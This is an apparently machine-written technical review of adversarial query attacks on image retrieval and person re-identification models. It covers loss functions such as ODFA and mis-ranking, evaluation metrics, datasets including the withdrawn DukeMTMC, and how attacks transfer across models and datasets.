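# Adversarial queries against image retrieval: ranking-based objectives and how they transfer to unseen galleries, datasets and models

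## How image retrieval ranks results, and what an attack on the query changes

Image retrieval is the task of finding the images in a stored collection that show the same thing as a query photograph. Given a tourist's picture of a church, a system should return other pictures of that church. Given a crop of a pedestrian from one surveillance camera, it should return crops of the same pedestrian from other cameras, which is called person re-identification, or re-ID. In both cases, current systems use a neural network to turn every image into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and rank the stored images (the gallery) by how close their embeddings are to the query's.

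An adversarial query is a query photograph whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly, so that the true matches drop down the ranking while the picture looks almost the same to a person. In principle the attacker could tamper with the gallery instead, but that would take more work than altering one query. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, decide against it because a gallery can hold millions of images, and Ding, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack*, add that an attacker usually has no access to the gallery.

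### From photograph to ranked list

In the standard landmark benchmarks, the query is a region cropped around a building. A convolutional network computes a grid of responses for each of many visual features, and a pooling step reduces each grid to one number. Li, Ji and colleagues attacked six models of this kind in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (2018). Each model combined one of three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 or ResNet101) with one of two pooling rules. MAC keeps the largest response in each grid, and GeM takes a generalised mean.

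Re-ID needs more preparation because it starts from video. In *Deep Learning for Person Re-identification*, Ye, Shen and colleagues (2020) break the work into five steps: collect the footage, cut out a box around each person, label which boxes show the same person, train the model, and retrieve. At retrieval, the model computes embeddings for the query and the gallery, and the system sorts the gallery by similarity to the query. Zheng and colleagues use pedestrian images of 256 by 128 pixels and embeddings of 2,048 numbers.

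Many systems scale every embedding to length 1. The distance d between two embeddings then lies between 0 and 2 and depends only on the angle between them (d² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity). Ranking results by increasing distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by decreasing cosine similarity.

Changing the query's pixels moves its embedding. The gallery's embeddings stay fixed, but their distances from the query change, and the system sorts by the new distances. A classifier's output depends only on the input image, but a ranked list also depends on the gallery, as Ding and colleagues point out. How far a true match falls therefore depends on how many other images lie near the query's new position. Attackers choose that position by optimising a loss function, which may measure distance from the clean (unaltered) embedding, closeness to images of the wrong identity, or the order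 of the whole list.

### Why there is no correct class to attack

Early work on adversarial images mostly concerned classifiers. A classifier picks one label from a fixed set, and the attacker lowers the probability of the right label, or raises that of a wrong one, until the prediction changes. Retrieval is an open-set problem, in which the people or buildings in the test images do not appear in the training images. Market-1501, a re-ID dataset from a university campus, has 751 people in its training set and 750 others in its test set. For landmarks, *Attention-Based Query Expansion Learning* (2020) confirms that SfM-120k, a common training set, contains none of the landmarks in the usual Oxford and Paris test sets.

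A query showing a person who was not in the training set has no correct class in the model. Zheng and colleagues analyze what a classification attack does to such a query. During training, their re-ID model has a final layer that computes scores p = Wf + b, one for each training identity, where f is the embedding and each row of W corresponds to one identity. This layer still gives some training identity the highest score for the new person, and the attack pushes f away from that identity's row of W. Retrieval ignores p and compares embeddings, so the attack works only to the extent that it also moves f away from the query's true matches. Pushing f away from another person's row is not a reliable way to do that.

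Classification is a poor guide to ranking, but attacking a classifier can still harm retrieval. Li and colleagues grouped landmark photographs into clusters, treated each cluster as a class and attacked the resulting classifier. Retrieval scores fell by 15% to 62% depending on the model, and fell most on VGG-16. Attacking the ranking directly was more effective on all six models.

The term "open-set" needs two qualifications. Some newer landmark models train on a cleaned version of Google Landmarks v2, and *Learning Super-Features for Image Retrieval* (2022) reports that this set contains several landmarks used as test queries, including the Eiffel Tower and the Bodleian Library. Those queries are not open-set for these models. The term also has another meaning in re-ID, where Ye and colleagues reserve it for searches in which the query person may be missing from the gallery. The usual re-ID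 benchmarks assume that the person is there.

### The datasets

Oxford5k and Paris6k hold roughly 5,000 and 6,400 photographs. Each has 55 queries, five for each of 11 landmarks. Radenović, Iscen and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Oxford and Paris*, relabelled both, because the old annotations contained errors and the best methods had come close to a perfect score. Their revisited versions have 70 queries each, with 4,993 gallery images for Oxford and 6,322 for Paris. Five annotators marked candidate matches as easy, hard, unclear or negative, and the labels give three protocols:

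- Easy counts only the easy images as true matches and ignores the hard ones.
- Medium counts both.
- Hard counts only the hard images, such as views under difficult light or from an awkward angle, and ignores the easy ones.

All three ignore the unclear images, meaning that the scoring treats them as if they were not in the gallery.

For re-ID, five datasets recur. The counts below follow Ye and colleagues.

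| Dataset | Images | People | Cameras | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 32,668 | 1,501 | 6 | University campus; 3,368 test queries |
| DukeMTMC | 36,411 | 1,404 | 8 | Duke University campus; withdrawn in 2019 |
| CUHK03 | 13,164 | 1,467 | 2 | Both hand-drawn and machine-detected boxes |
| MSMT17 | 126,441 | 4,101 | 15 | Indoor and outdoor, over four days |
| VIPeR | 1,264 | 632 | 2 | Two images per person |

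Other papers give different counts. *Person Transfer GAN to Bridge Domain Gap for Person Re-Identification* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which introduced MSMT17, lists 1,812 people for DukeMTMC and 28,192 bounding boxes for CUHK03.

DukeMTMC has had no official source since 2019. Researchers filmed about 2,000 people on the Duke campus in March 2014 and put the data on a public website. The site came down on 25 April 2019 after an investigation by the university's ethics board, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). The board had approved recording in a defined indoor space and access only on request. Carlo Tomasi, the professor responsible, apologised in a letter, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). Researchers kept using the data. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, by Peng, Mathur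 and Narayanan, found at least 135 later papers that used it, at least 116 of them through derived sets such as DukeMTMC-reID, the version that re-ID work relies on. *ALADIN* (2026), a re-ID method, still uses it as a benchmark.

### Rank-1, average precision and two drop rates

Rank-1, which some papers call Recall@1, is the share of queries whose first result is a true match. It ignores every result below the first. Average precision (AP) uses the whole ranking. For each true match, it computes the fraction of results up to and including that match that are true matches, then averages these fractions over all the true matches. The mean of AP over all queries is mAP.

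In this example, a query has three true matches in the gallery. An attack moves them from ranks 1, 2 and 4 to ranks 20, 50 and 100. The middle row shows a much weaker attack for comparison.

| | Ranks of the true matches | First result correct? | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean query | 1, 2, 4 | Yes | (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.917 |
| Weak attack | 2, 4, 5 | No | (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.533 |
| Strong attack | 20, 50, 100 | No | (1/20 + 2/50 + 3/100) / 3 = 0.040 |

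Rank-1 is 0 after both attacks. But the first five results still include every match after the weak attack and none after the strong one, so the strong attack lowers AP more. On VIPeR, each query has a single true match, so AP is 1 divided by that match's rank.

Attack papers usually report a relative loss. Li and colleagues define the drop rate for any score M as (M clean − M attacked) / M clean. In the example above, the strong attack lowers AP from 0.917 to 0.040, a drop rate of about 96%. Papers then average over many results to get the mean drop rate (mDR), but landmark and re-ID researchers average differently.

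In their work on landmark retrieval, Li and colleagues calculate mDR for each model as the plain mean of the drop rates in 14 scores. Eight are mAP values, one each for the original Oxford5k and Paris6k and three each for the revisited versions under Easy, Medium and Hard. The other six are mP@10, the fraction of true matches among the first ten results, on the revisited sets. For AlexNet with MAC pooling under the cluster-label attack, the 14 drops range from 8% to 25%, with a mean of 15.47%. Each drop has the same weight however low the clean score was, and clean scores vary a lot. ResNet101 with GeM pooling, for example, has a clean mAP of 80.6 on revisited Oxford under Easy and 38.5 under Hard.

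In the re-ID work, mDR is a single score for a group of models. *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) averages mAP over all the tested models before and after the attack, then takes the relative drop between the two averages. Models with a high clean score therefore count for more. Suppose an attack cuts one model from 80 to 60 and another from 20 to 5. The separate drops are 25% and 75%, with a mean of 50%, but the average mAP falls from 50 to 32.5, a drop of only 35%. For one attack on eight models, the paper reports an mDR of 37.0%, while the mean of the eight separate drops is about 43%. Landmark mDR and re-ID mDR are different quantities, so they shouldn't be used to rank attacks across the two fields.

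### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker can inspect

Without a limit on pixel changes, an attacker could replace the whole photograph. The perturbation budget, ε, limits how far each pixel value can move on the scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 250 anything from 242 to 255, the top of the scale. The limit applies to each value separately, so all 98,304 values of a 256-by-128 colour image can change at once, each by up to 8. Zheng and colleagues tried budgets from 2 to 16; Bian and colleagues use 8 throughout.

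Attackers are also limited by their access to the model. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. In practice, the gradients matter most because they give, for every pixel, the direction of change that improves the attacker's loss. The attacker takes many small steps in those directions. The operator of a surveillance system is unlikely to share the gradients. In the black-box case, the attacker can instead develop the query on a different model, called the surrogate, and then submit it to the victim, the model under attack. The attack's transfer is the harm that carries over from the surrogate to the victim.

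White-box results can also involve unseen images. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues used the same network as surrogate and victim, but they computed the perturbation from 1,691 images in SfM-30k, another training set of landmark photographs, and tested it on the queries and galleries of Oxford and Paris.

### Three ways in which the victim can differ

Bian and colleagues distinguish three ways the real target can differ from the attacker's setup, and test six combinations of them. They use three re-ID models trained on DukeMTMC as surrogates.

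In a cross-model attack, the victim has a different architecture from the surrogates. The surrogates include a vision transformer and a plain network that computes one embedding for the whole body. The victim might be MGN, a network that also analyses parts of the body separately. The queries and the victim's training data still come from DukeMTMC.

In a cross-dataset attack, the victim model has the same architecture as the model used to compute the attack, but the data is different. The victim's training images and the queries both come from Market-1501, which was not used to compute the attack.

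In the cross-test setting, the query comes from a different dataset than the one the victim model was trained on, as when a pedestrian image from VIPeR is given to a model trained on Market-1501. Bian and colleagues consider this the most practical case, since the victim model could have been trained on any data. Earlier re-ID attack papers mostly left it out.

Cross-test is also hard for a system that is not under attack. Wei and colleagues found that a model trained on CUHK03 reached a rank-1 of only 2.0% on PRID, another small re-ID dataset. Bian and colleagues tested eight models on DukeMTMC queries. The models' average clean mAP was 65.0 after training on DukeMTMC and 21.6 after training on Market-1501. A drop rate of 50% would lower mAP by about 32 points for the DukeMTMC-trained models and about 11 for the Market-trained ones.

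## Losses that push the query's embedding away from its clean position

A loss that only pushes the query's embedding away from its clean position is a displacement loss. The true matches lie close to that position, so moving the embedding far from it should also move it far from the matches. The attacker needs one query photograph and a copy of the model, but no identity labels, gallery access or other images.

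### The opposite-direction feature attack

Zheng and colleagues proposed one such loss in 2018 and named their method the opposite-direction feature attack, or ODFA. Write u for the clean query's embedding scaled to length 1, and v for the perturbed query's embedding scaled the same way. The loss is

J = ‖v + u‖²

and the attack tries to make it small. J is 0 when v = −u, meaning that the perturbed query's embedding points exactly opposite to the clean one. A true match that had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the clean query would then have a similarity of −0.8 to the perturbed query, which should put it near the bottom of the ranking.

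The attack runs in a loop:

1. Start from the clean image and compute u once.
2. Compute v for the current image, then the gradient of J with respect to every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry, and move each pixel value by 1 in the direction that lowers J.
4. Clip the result. A value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to that limit, and a value below 0 or above 255 goes back into range.
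5. Return to step 2.

For their iterative attacks, Zheng and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. A pixel that keeps moving in the same direction therefore reaches its limit a few steps before the attack ends. Using only the gradient's sign suits a budget that applies to each pixel value separately, because the attack loses nothing by moving unimportant pixels as far as important ones.

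The update formula printed in the paper adds each step to the original image, not to the result of the previous step. Read literally, it would never move a pixel by more than 1, so the steps must be meant to accumulate.

### Why class predictions give a poor direction for new identities

Zheng and colleagues compared ODFA with three attacks borrowed from classification. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε that lowers the probability of the class the model currently predicts. The basic iterative method does the same in many small steps. The iterative least-likely class method also takes small steps, but raises the probability of the class the model ranks last.

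The first two attacks push the embedding f away from one training identity's row of the weight matrix W, and the least-likely method pushes f towards another such row. Pushing away from the predicted identity's row is effective for people in the training set, because that row should point roughly the same way as f, but it is unreliable for people outside the training set. If the loss also includes the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, the direction of the push includes a weighted average of the other rows, but it is still built only from rows of W.

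W has one row for each of the 751 training identities in Market-1501, so its rows span at most 751 of the embedding's 2,048 dimensions. Changing f along the other 1,297 or more dimensions does not affect any class score. A class-based attack therefore gets no signal about those dimensions and will disturb them only by accident, even if they hold features that link a new person to their true matches.

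Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks on Market-1501 and on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They trained the bird model on 100 species and tested it on the other 100. For a closed-set comparison, they attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier, which sees very small images from the same ten classes in training and testing. The table gives, as percentages, rank-1 for the two retrieval sets and classification accuracy for CIFAR-10. Each "class-based" column shows the most damaging of the three class-based attacks at that budget.

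| ε | Market-1501, ODFA | Market-1501, class-based | CUB, ODFA | CUB, class-based | CIFAR-10, ODFA | CIFAR-10, class-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 88.56 | 88.56 | 44.53 | 44.53 | 93.14 | 93.14 |
| 2 | 82.54 | 81.06 | 39.26 | 37.61 | 57.00 | 15.50 |
| 4 | 53.59 | 61.19 | 26.18 | 26.49 | 27.58 | 4.98 |
| 8 | 11.02 | 28.12 | 7.95 | 13.50 | 1.81 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 2.64 | 11.73 | 2.97 | 9.91 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
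| 16 | 0.68 | 4.87 | 1.81 | 8.74 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

(The paper's main text gives 0.62 instead of 0.68 for Market-1501 at ε = 16.)

On both retrieval sets, ODFA is slightly weaker than class-based attacks at ε = 2 and clearly stronger from ε = 8. The gap is wider further down the ranking. At ε = 16 on Market-1501, a true match still appears in the top ten for 14.31% of queries under the best class-based attack, and for 2.88% under ODFA. Pushing a single match out of first place is fairly easy, and class-based attacks do it for most queries, but pushing all the matches out of the top ten requires moving the query's embedding further.

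On CIFAR-10 the advantage disappears, at least for the top prediction. Zheng and colleagues explain that ODFA lowers the score of the correct class without raising that of any particular other class, so a confident prediction takes longer to change. ODFA does, however, push the correct class towards the bottom of the list. At ε = 16 the correct class is among the top five for only 0.76% of images, compared with 21.47% under the best class-based attack and 50% for random guessing.

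This pattern fits the argument about unseen identities but doesn't isolate their effect, because the CIFAR-10 experiment also changes the network, the image size and the task. A cleaner test would keep the re-ID model and compare attacks on queries of people who were in its training data with attacks on queries of people who weren't.

### Three formulas for the same objective

Later papers write displacement losses in other ways, and most of the differences are cosmetic. Let c be the cosine similarity between the clean and the perturbed embedding. Both u and v have length 1, so c = u·v and

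- ‖v + u‖² = 2 + 2c, which ODFA minimises;
- ‖v − u‖² = 2 − 2c, the squared Euclidean distance, which an attacker would maximise;
- u·v = c, which an attacker would minimise.

All three losses are best for the attacker when c is as low as possible. At every point, their gradients are multiples of the same vector, and the sign step removes the scale factor. Attacks that start from the same image with the same step size and budget would therefore produce the same perturbation under all three losses.

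In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) use the squared distance as the loss and note that this amounts to minimising cosine similarity. With a budget of 4 and 100 steps, the attack reduced mAP to nearly zero on the revisited Oxford and Paris sets for CLIP, which is trained on image-caption pairs. The attacker needed the model's gradients but no access to the gallery.

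The cosine form comes from *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (Tolias, Radenovic and Chum, 2019). Its non-targeted loss is c + λ‖x − x_c‖², where x_c is the clean image, x the perturbed one and λ a weight. Tolias and colleagues write that no one had used this exact formulation before. The claim is fair for the two terms together, but the first term is ODFA's loss apart from constants. The second term replaces the fixed budget with a penalty, so every change to the image adds to the loss, but no single pixel has a hard limit. The paper gives this loss as background. Its own experiments concern a targeted attack, which for example makes a picture of a flower retrieve the results that a hidden photograph of a tower would.

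The equivalence holds only for embeddings of length 1, and not for every distance. According to Tolias and colleagues, the closest earlier attack was the universal perturbation of Li and colleagues, which maximised the sum of absolute differences between embeddings. That sum isn't a function of c, so maximising it can produce a different perturbation.

Despite the name "opposite-direction", ODFA can turn the embedding by at most a right angle in the model that Zheng and colleagues attack. That embedding is the pooled output of a ResNet-50, and the standard version of the network replaces negative values with zero just before pooling. No entry of the embedding can then be negative, so the cosine similarity between two embeddings can't fall below 0. Many landmark models subtract a mean from the embedding after pooling, as part of a step called whitening, which makes negative similarities possible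 again.

A displacement loss controls how far the embedding turns but not in which direction, so a partial turn weakens the guarantee about the true matches. Consider again a match with a similarity of 0.8 to the clean query. At c = −1, its similarity to the perturbed query must be −0.8. At c = 0, it can be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6. At c = 0.5, the range is −0.12 to 0.92, so the match could even be closer to the query than before the attack.

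Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020), in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, explain that pushing alone can send the query into a region with no other images. The true matches may then still be the nearest ones, and the attack needs a larger displacement to change the ranking than if it moved the query towards another person's images. A mis-ranking loss moves the query in that direction by bringing images of the wrong people closer, but it needs those images.

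### The gradient is zero at the clean image

ODFA starts from the clean image, and this causes a problem that the paper's derivation hides. Let f′ be the perturbed query's embedding before scaling, so that v = f′/‖f′‖. Differentiating c with the scaling included gives

∂c/∂f′ = (u − c·v) / ‖f′‖

At the start, v = u and c = 1, so the numerator is u − u = 0 and the gradient of J = 2 + 2c is also zero. Passing this zero vector back through the network gives zero for every pixel, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image does not change at this step or any later one. The gradient must be zero here because the clean image has the highest possible similarity to itself, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its maximum.

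Zheng and colleagues' equation 7 instead gives −2(v + u) as the direction that lowers the loss, which equals −4u at the first step. The formula is correct if v is a free vector, but v comes from scaling f′ to unit length. Moving f′ along −u shortens it without turning it, and the scaling cancels the change. In two dimensions, an embedding of (1, 0) that shrinks to (0.9, 0) is scaled back to (1, 0). A sideways move to (1, 0.1) does turn it, but c falls only from 1 to 0.995. Near the start, the loss changes with the square of the displacement, so the gradient at the start is zero.

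Leaving the embeddings unscaled solves the problem for only some displacement losses. The table gives the gradient with respect to f′ at the clean image, where f is the clean embedding before scaling.

| Loss | Both embeddings scaled to length 1 | Raw embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the sum (ODFA) | 0 | 4f |
| Squared distance | 0 | 0 |
| Inner product | 0 | f |

An attack on squared distance can't start from the clean image in either case, because the gradient is zero there. The non-targeted loss of Tolias and colleagues can't either, since its penalty term is also flat at that point. Their targeted attacks do start from an unaltered image, where the gradient isn't zero because the image's embedding differs from the target's.

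ODFA clearly did move the query, given how far rank-1 fell. The gradient may have been non-zero at the start because the code used raw embeddings, or because it treated the length of f′ as a constant when computing the gradient. Rounding errors could also have been enough on their own, since they leave tiny non-zero values where the gradient should be exactly zero, and taking the sign turns each of them into a full step. The first step would then be close to random noise, and the later steps would have a real gradient to follow. The instructions that Zheng, Zheng and colleagues published with the code for *A reID* explain how to run the attacks but don't mention the starting point. A wasted first step would hurt most at ε = 2, where the attack has only two or three steps, and that is the budget at which ODFA trails the class-based attacks on both retrieval sets. This is only suggestive, because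 nobody appears to have varied the starting point while holding everything else fixed.

The self-metric attack of Bouniot and colleagues avoids the problem by starting from a copy of the query shifted slightly in a random direction. The attack then pushes the copy's embedding away from the original's. Because the shift makes the two embeddings differ, the distance between them has a usable gradient. The shift can be very small, because the sign step discards the size of the gradient. *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence* (2021) describes the same attack with the roles reversed, using the noisy copy as the fixed reference point, which also gives a usable gradient.

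Bouniot and colleagues report that the self-metric attack beats ODFA by a large margin and does about as well as attacks that push the query away from a second, real photograph of the same person. The margin over ODFA is surprising given the algebra above. If both attacks scale their embeddings to length 1, their losses are equivalent, and the difference must come from something else, such as the starting point or the number of steps. If they use raw embeddings, the losses differ, because one rewards a longer embedding and the other pulls the embedding toward the fixed point −f. Papers often leave out these details, which can greatly change how well attacks with the same stated aim perform.

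### Other architectures and landmark photographs

Zheng and colleagues also attacked a stronger re-ID model, which computes separate embeddings for parts of the body. At ε = 16, ODFA lowered its rank-1 from 92.70 to 34.00 and its mAP from 77.14 to 21.52. The single-step fast gradient method lowered rank-1 almost as far, to 37.11, while the two iterative class-based attacks left it above 72.

The 34.00 most likely comes from a white-box attack rather than transfer, even though the model is new. Early in the paper, Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker has the victim's parameters and architecture. They describe the part-based network as the victim and mention no surrogate for it, whereas they identify the surrogate in their transfer experiment. However, they never state outright that they used the part-based model's own gradients.

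In the transfer experiment, the perturbed queries were computed on a ResNet-50 with ε = 16 and submitted to a DenseNet-121, whose layers are connected differently.

| DenseNet-121 on Market-1501 | Clean queries | Queries perturbed on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 | 89.96 | 10.24 |
| A true match in the first ten | 97.48 | 25.71 |
| mAP | 73.39 | 7.88 |

The drop rate in mAP is 89% on the other architecture, against 99% on the ResNet-50 itself, so most of the attack's effect transferred. But the attack used ε = 16, twice the budget that Bian and colleagues later used. Both networks were also trained on the same Market-1501 images, so the result shows transfer between models only. Zheng and colleagues give no transfer figures for the class-based attacks, so it is unclear whether displacement transfers any better.

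The part-based model lost 63% of its rank-1 accuracy, apparently to an attacker with full access, while DenseNet-121 lost 89% to an attacker who had never used it. The size of the drop evidently depends on the victim model's design as well as on the attacker's access.

The journal version of the paper, *U-Turn* (2023), extends the evaluation to five retrieval datasets and finds that ODFA consistently does more damage than attacks on the classifier. It also adapts the attack to systems that compute a query's embedding at several image sizes, a common way to improve landmark retrieval. Figures for the original Oxford5k and Paris6k sets come from the accompanying code repository, where layumi (2019), in *oxford-paris-attack*, lists mAP before and after the attack:

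| Model | Oxford5k | Paris6k |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 with GeM pooling, several image sizes | 88.2 → 2.24 | 92.5 → 4.78 |
| ResNet101 with GeM pooling, one size | 86.24 → 0.80 | 90.66 → 3.00 |
| VGG-16 with GeM pooling, one size | 85.24 → 0.64 | 86.28 → 1.85 |

The repository's summary doesn't state the perturbation budget, so these figures can't be compared directly with other landmark attacks, but they show that displacement works on buildings as well as on pedestrians. Using several image sizes makes the victim model slightly harder to attack, probably because, as Tolias and colleagues suggest, adversarial perturbations tend to consist of fine detail, which shrinking an image changes or removes. An attack that works at full size may therefore be weaker at half size unless the attacker optimises for both.

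### Training a network to displace queries

ODFA runs a new optimisation for every query. *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a perturbation generator, a network that takes a query and outputs a perturbation for that image in one pass. The zero gradient is not a problem here because a generator with random initial weights already outputs a nonzero perturbation.

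The generator's training combines three losses. One penalises visible differences from the original image. Another comes from a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell perturbed images from real ones, which the generator tries to fool. The third does the displacing:

L = max( d(x, x′) + m − d(x, x̃), 0 )

Here x is the clean query, x̃ the perturbed query, x′ the most distant of the query's neighbours in the training batch, d the distance between embeddings, and m a margin, set to 1. The loss reaches zero once x̃ is farther from x than x′ is, by at least m. The formula resembles losses that compare matches with non-matches, but the generator can't change d(x, x′), so until the loss reaches zero, its gradient is the same as that of plain displacement. The neighbour x′ only determines when the loss reaches zero, and Zhao and colleagues need no labels to find it.

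Each target model had its own generator. A generator trained on 1,691 unlabelled landmark photographs from SfM-30k cut the mAP of VGG-16 with GeM pooling on Oxford5k from 84.9 to 9.3. One trained on 2,000 general images from ImageNet did nearly as well, cutting mAP to 11.2. Gaussian noise of the same strength left mAP at 84.7, so the damage comes from the pattern of the perturbation rather than its size.

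In re-ID, noise alone did more harm. On Market-1501 it reduced the mAP of a ResNet-50 from 72.2 to 53.7, and the generator reduced it to 1.0. The part-based MGN held up better, falling from 87.0 to 11.6. This agrees with the part-based result for ODFA, and Zhao and colleagues also suggest that combining local and global features makes the model harder to attack. However, they used a large budget, allowing a change of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. That is about 25 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, more than three times the ε = 8 at which ODFA reduced rank-1 to 11.02.

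Zhao and colleagues then submitted queries made for one landmark model to others. All the models had learned from SfM-30k, so only the network and the pooling rule changed. These are the mAP values on Paris6k for the two models with GeM pooling:

| Generator trained against | Tested on VGG-16 | Tested on ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| VGG-16 | 17.7 | 36.2 |
| ResNet101 | 43.0 | 26.2 |

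Changing only the pooling rule weakened the attack very little. A generator trained against VGG-16 with MAC pooling did more damage to the GeM version (15.8) than the generator trained against that version. Changing the network weakened the attack more, by an amount that depended on the direction of transfer. Queries made on VGG-16 removed 60% of ResNet101's mAP, while queries made on ResNet101 removed 50% of VGG-16's. Zhao and colleagues describe the damage from ResNet to VGG models as slight, which understates the loss of half the score.

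They also suggest that the target's architecture could stay a black box, because the loss uses only the distances between output embeddings. This is true of computing the loss, but training the generator by gradient descent also requires gradients through the target network, so the attacker needs white-box access to at least one model. The discriminator makes the perturbations harder to see but does not add to the damage. Without it, mAP on Oxford5k was 9.1 instead of 9.3.

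## Losses that make wrong identities closer than right ones

A displacement loss moves the query away from its clean position but does not control where it ends up. An attacker who also has pictures of other people can move the query away from images of the right person and towards images of someone else. Many re-ID researchers already train their models with a loss that does the opposite, so the attacker can reverse that loss.

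### Reversing the triplet loss

The triplet loss compares an anchor image a with a positive p, which shows the same person, and a negative n, which shows another person. In the form that Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) give in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, with d for the distance between embeddings and m for a margin, each triplet contributes

L = max( d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m, 0 )

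Training changes the network's weights to lower L, which reaches zero once the positive is closer to the anchor than the negative is, by at least m. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, uses the query q as the anchor, swaps p and n, and changes the query's pixels instead:

L = max( d(q, n) − d(q, p) + m, 0 )

This version reaches zero once the wrong person is closer than the right one by at least m.

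If the embeddings have length 1 and d is the squared distance, the difference between the two distances is simple. Let v be the perturbed query's embedding, and let p and n now stand for the embeddings of the other two images. Then

‖v − n‖² − ‖v − p‖² = 2 v·(p − n)

To lower this loss, the attacker moves v in the direction n − p, which points from the right person's image to the wrong person's. This direction depends on real images, not on the rows of a classifier's weight matrix. The loss also has a usable gradient at the clean image in almost every case, whereas a displacement loss on scaled embeddings has zero gradient there. However, the attacker needs at least two other images and must know which of them shows the same person as the query.

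### Attacks on the distance between two images

Bai and colleagues base their attacks on the distance between one query and one gallery image. Their non-targeted attack increases this distance when both images show the same person, and their targeted attack reduces it when the images show different people. They perturb the gallery images and leave the query clean, so their results apply to an attacker who can tamper with the gallery. However, because the distance is symmetric, the same loss can also be used to perturb the query.

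With ε = 5, the non-targeted attack cut the mAP of a ResNet-50 on Market-1501 from 77.5 to 0.4. An attack on the same model's class predictions, also in small steps, left mAP at 52.9. The mean distance between a query and its true matches rose from 0.80 to 1.42. If these distances are not squared, 1.42 is about the distance between two perpendicular unit vectors (√2 ≈ 1.41).

The attack was much weaker on models other than the surrogate. Images perturbed using that ResNet-50 lowered the mAP of a ResNeXt-50 from 78.2 to 25.1 and that of a DenseNet-121 from 79.1 to 29.4. The mAP of HACNN, a re-ID model that uses attention to focus on parts of the image, fell from 75.3 to 43.5. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step's gradient into the next step, made the attack slightly weaker on the surrogate but stronger on every other model. HACNN's mAP fell to 38.0 with momentum, and to 30.5 when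 Bai and colleagues attacked an ensemble of three surrogates instead of one.

The surrogate's training loss affected transfer as much as its architecture did. Bai and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 as an identity classifier and another with the triplet loss. Perturbations made on the triplet-trained network lowered the classifier's mAP to 38.7. Perturbations made on a ResNeXt-50 and a DenseNet-121, both also trained as classifiers, lowered it further, to 26.9 and 24.7, despite their different architectures.

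The furthest-negative attack of Bouniot and colleagues perturbs the query to push it away from all available images of the same person and pull it towards all available images of the person whose images lie furthest from the query. A nearer person would be easier to reach, but the query could then end up close to its old neighbours, with the true matches still fairly high in the ranking. Bouniot and colleagues found that pulling towards the furthest person did more damage than pulling towards a random one at every budget they tried.

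They also compared pushing and pulling separately. Pushing did more damage at small budgets, because a weak pull can by chance bring the query nearer to some of its true matches. Pulling did more at large budgets, where the query can move far enough to reach another group of images. Combining the two did more damage than either alone at every budget. If at least one other image is available, Bouniot and colleagues recommend the furthest-negative attack over their self-metric attack, which needs only the query.

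### The mis-ranking loss

The furthest-negative attack optimises each query separately and needs pictures of the person in it. In *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead train a perturbation generator with the reversed triplet loss. Training requires images with identity labels, but the trained generator needs only the query. The attacker never uses the victim's gallery.

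For each image in a training batch, the mis-ranking loss is

L = max( D_wrong − D_right + Δ, 0 )

where

- D_wrong is the largest squared distance from the perturbed image to an image of another person in the batch;
- D_right is the smallest squared distance from the perturbed image to another image of the same person;
- Δ is the margin.

The loss for a batch is the sum of its images' terms. Each term compares the farthest wrong image with the nearest right one, so it reaches zero only when every wrong image is closer than every right one by at least Δ. A widely used version of the triplet loss trains re-ID models on the farthest positive and the nearest negative in each batch. The mis-ranking loss is that version with the labels "same person" and "different person" exchanged.

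In this example, a query has two right images, A and B, and two wrong ones, C and D, and Δ is 0.3. The table gives squared distances from the query at three points during an attack.

| | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | Loss | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.5 | A, B, C, D |
| Partway | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.5 | C, A, D, B |
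| Finished | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 − 1.3 + 0.3 = 0 | C, D, A, B |

Partway through the attack, a wrong image ranks first, so the query fails on rank-1. The loss is still positive because A is closer than D. A loss built from the nearest wrong image and the farthest right one would be zero at this point (0.6 − 1.2 + 0.3 is negative), and the attack would stop with a true match in second place.

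Only two images at a time contribute to the gradient for a given query. At the start these are A, which pushes the query away, and D, which pulls it closer. B and C have no effect until one of them becomes the nearest right image or the farthest wrong one.

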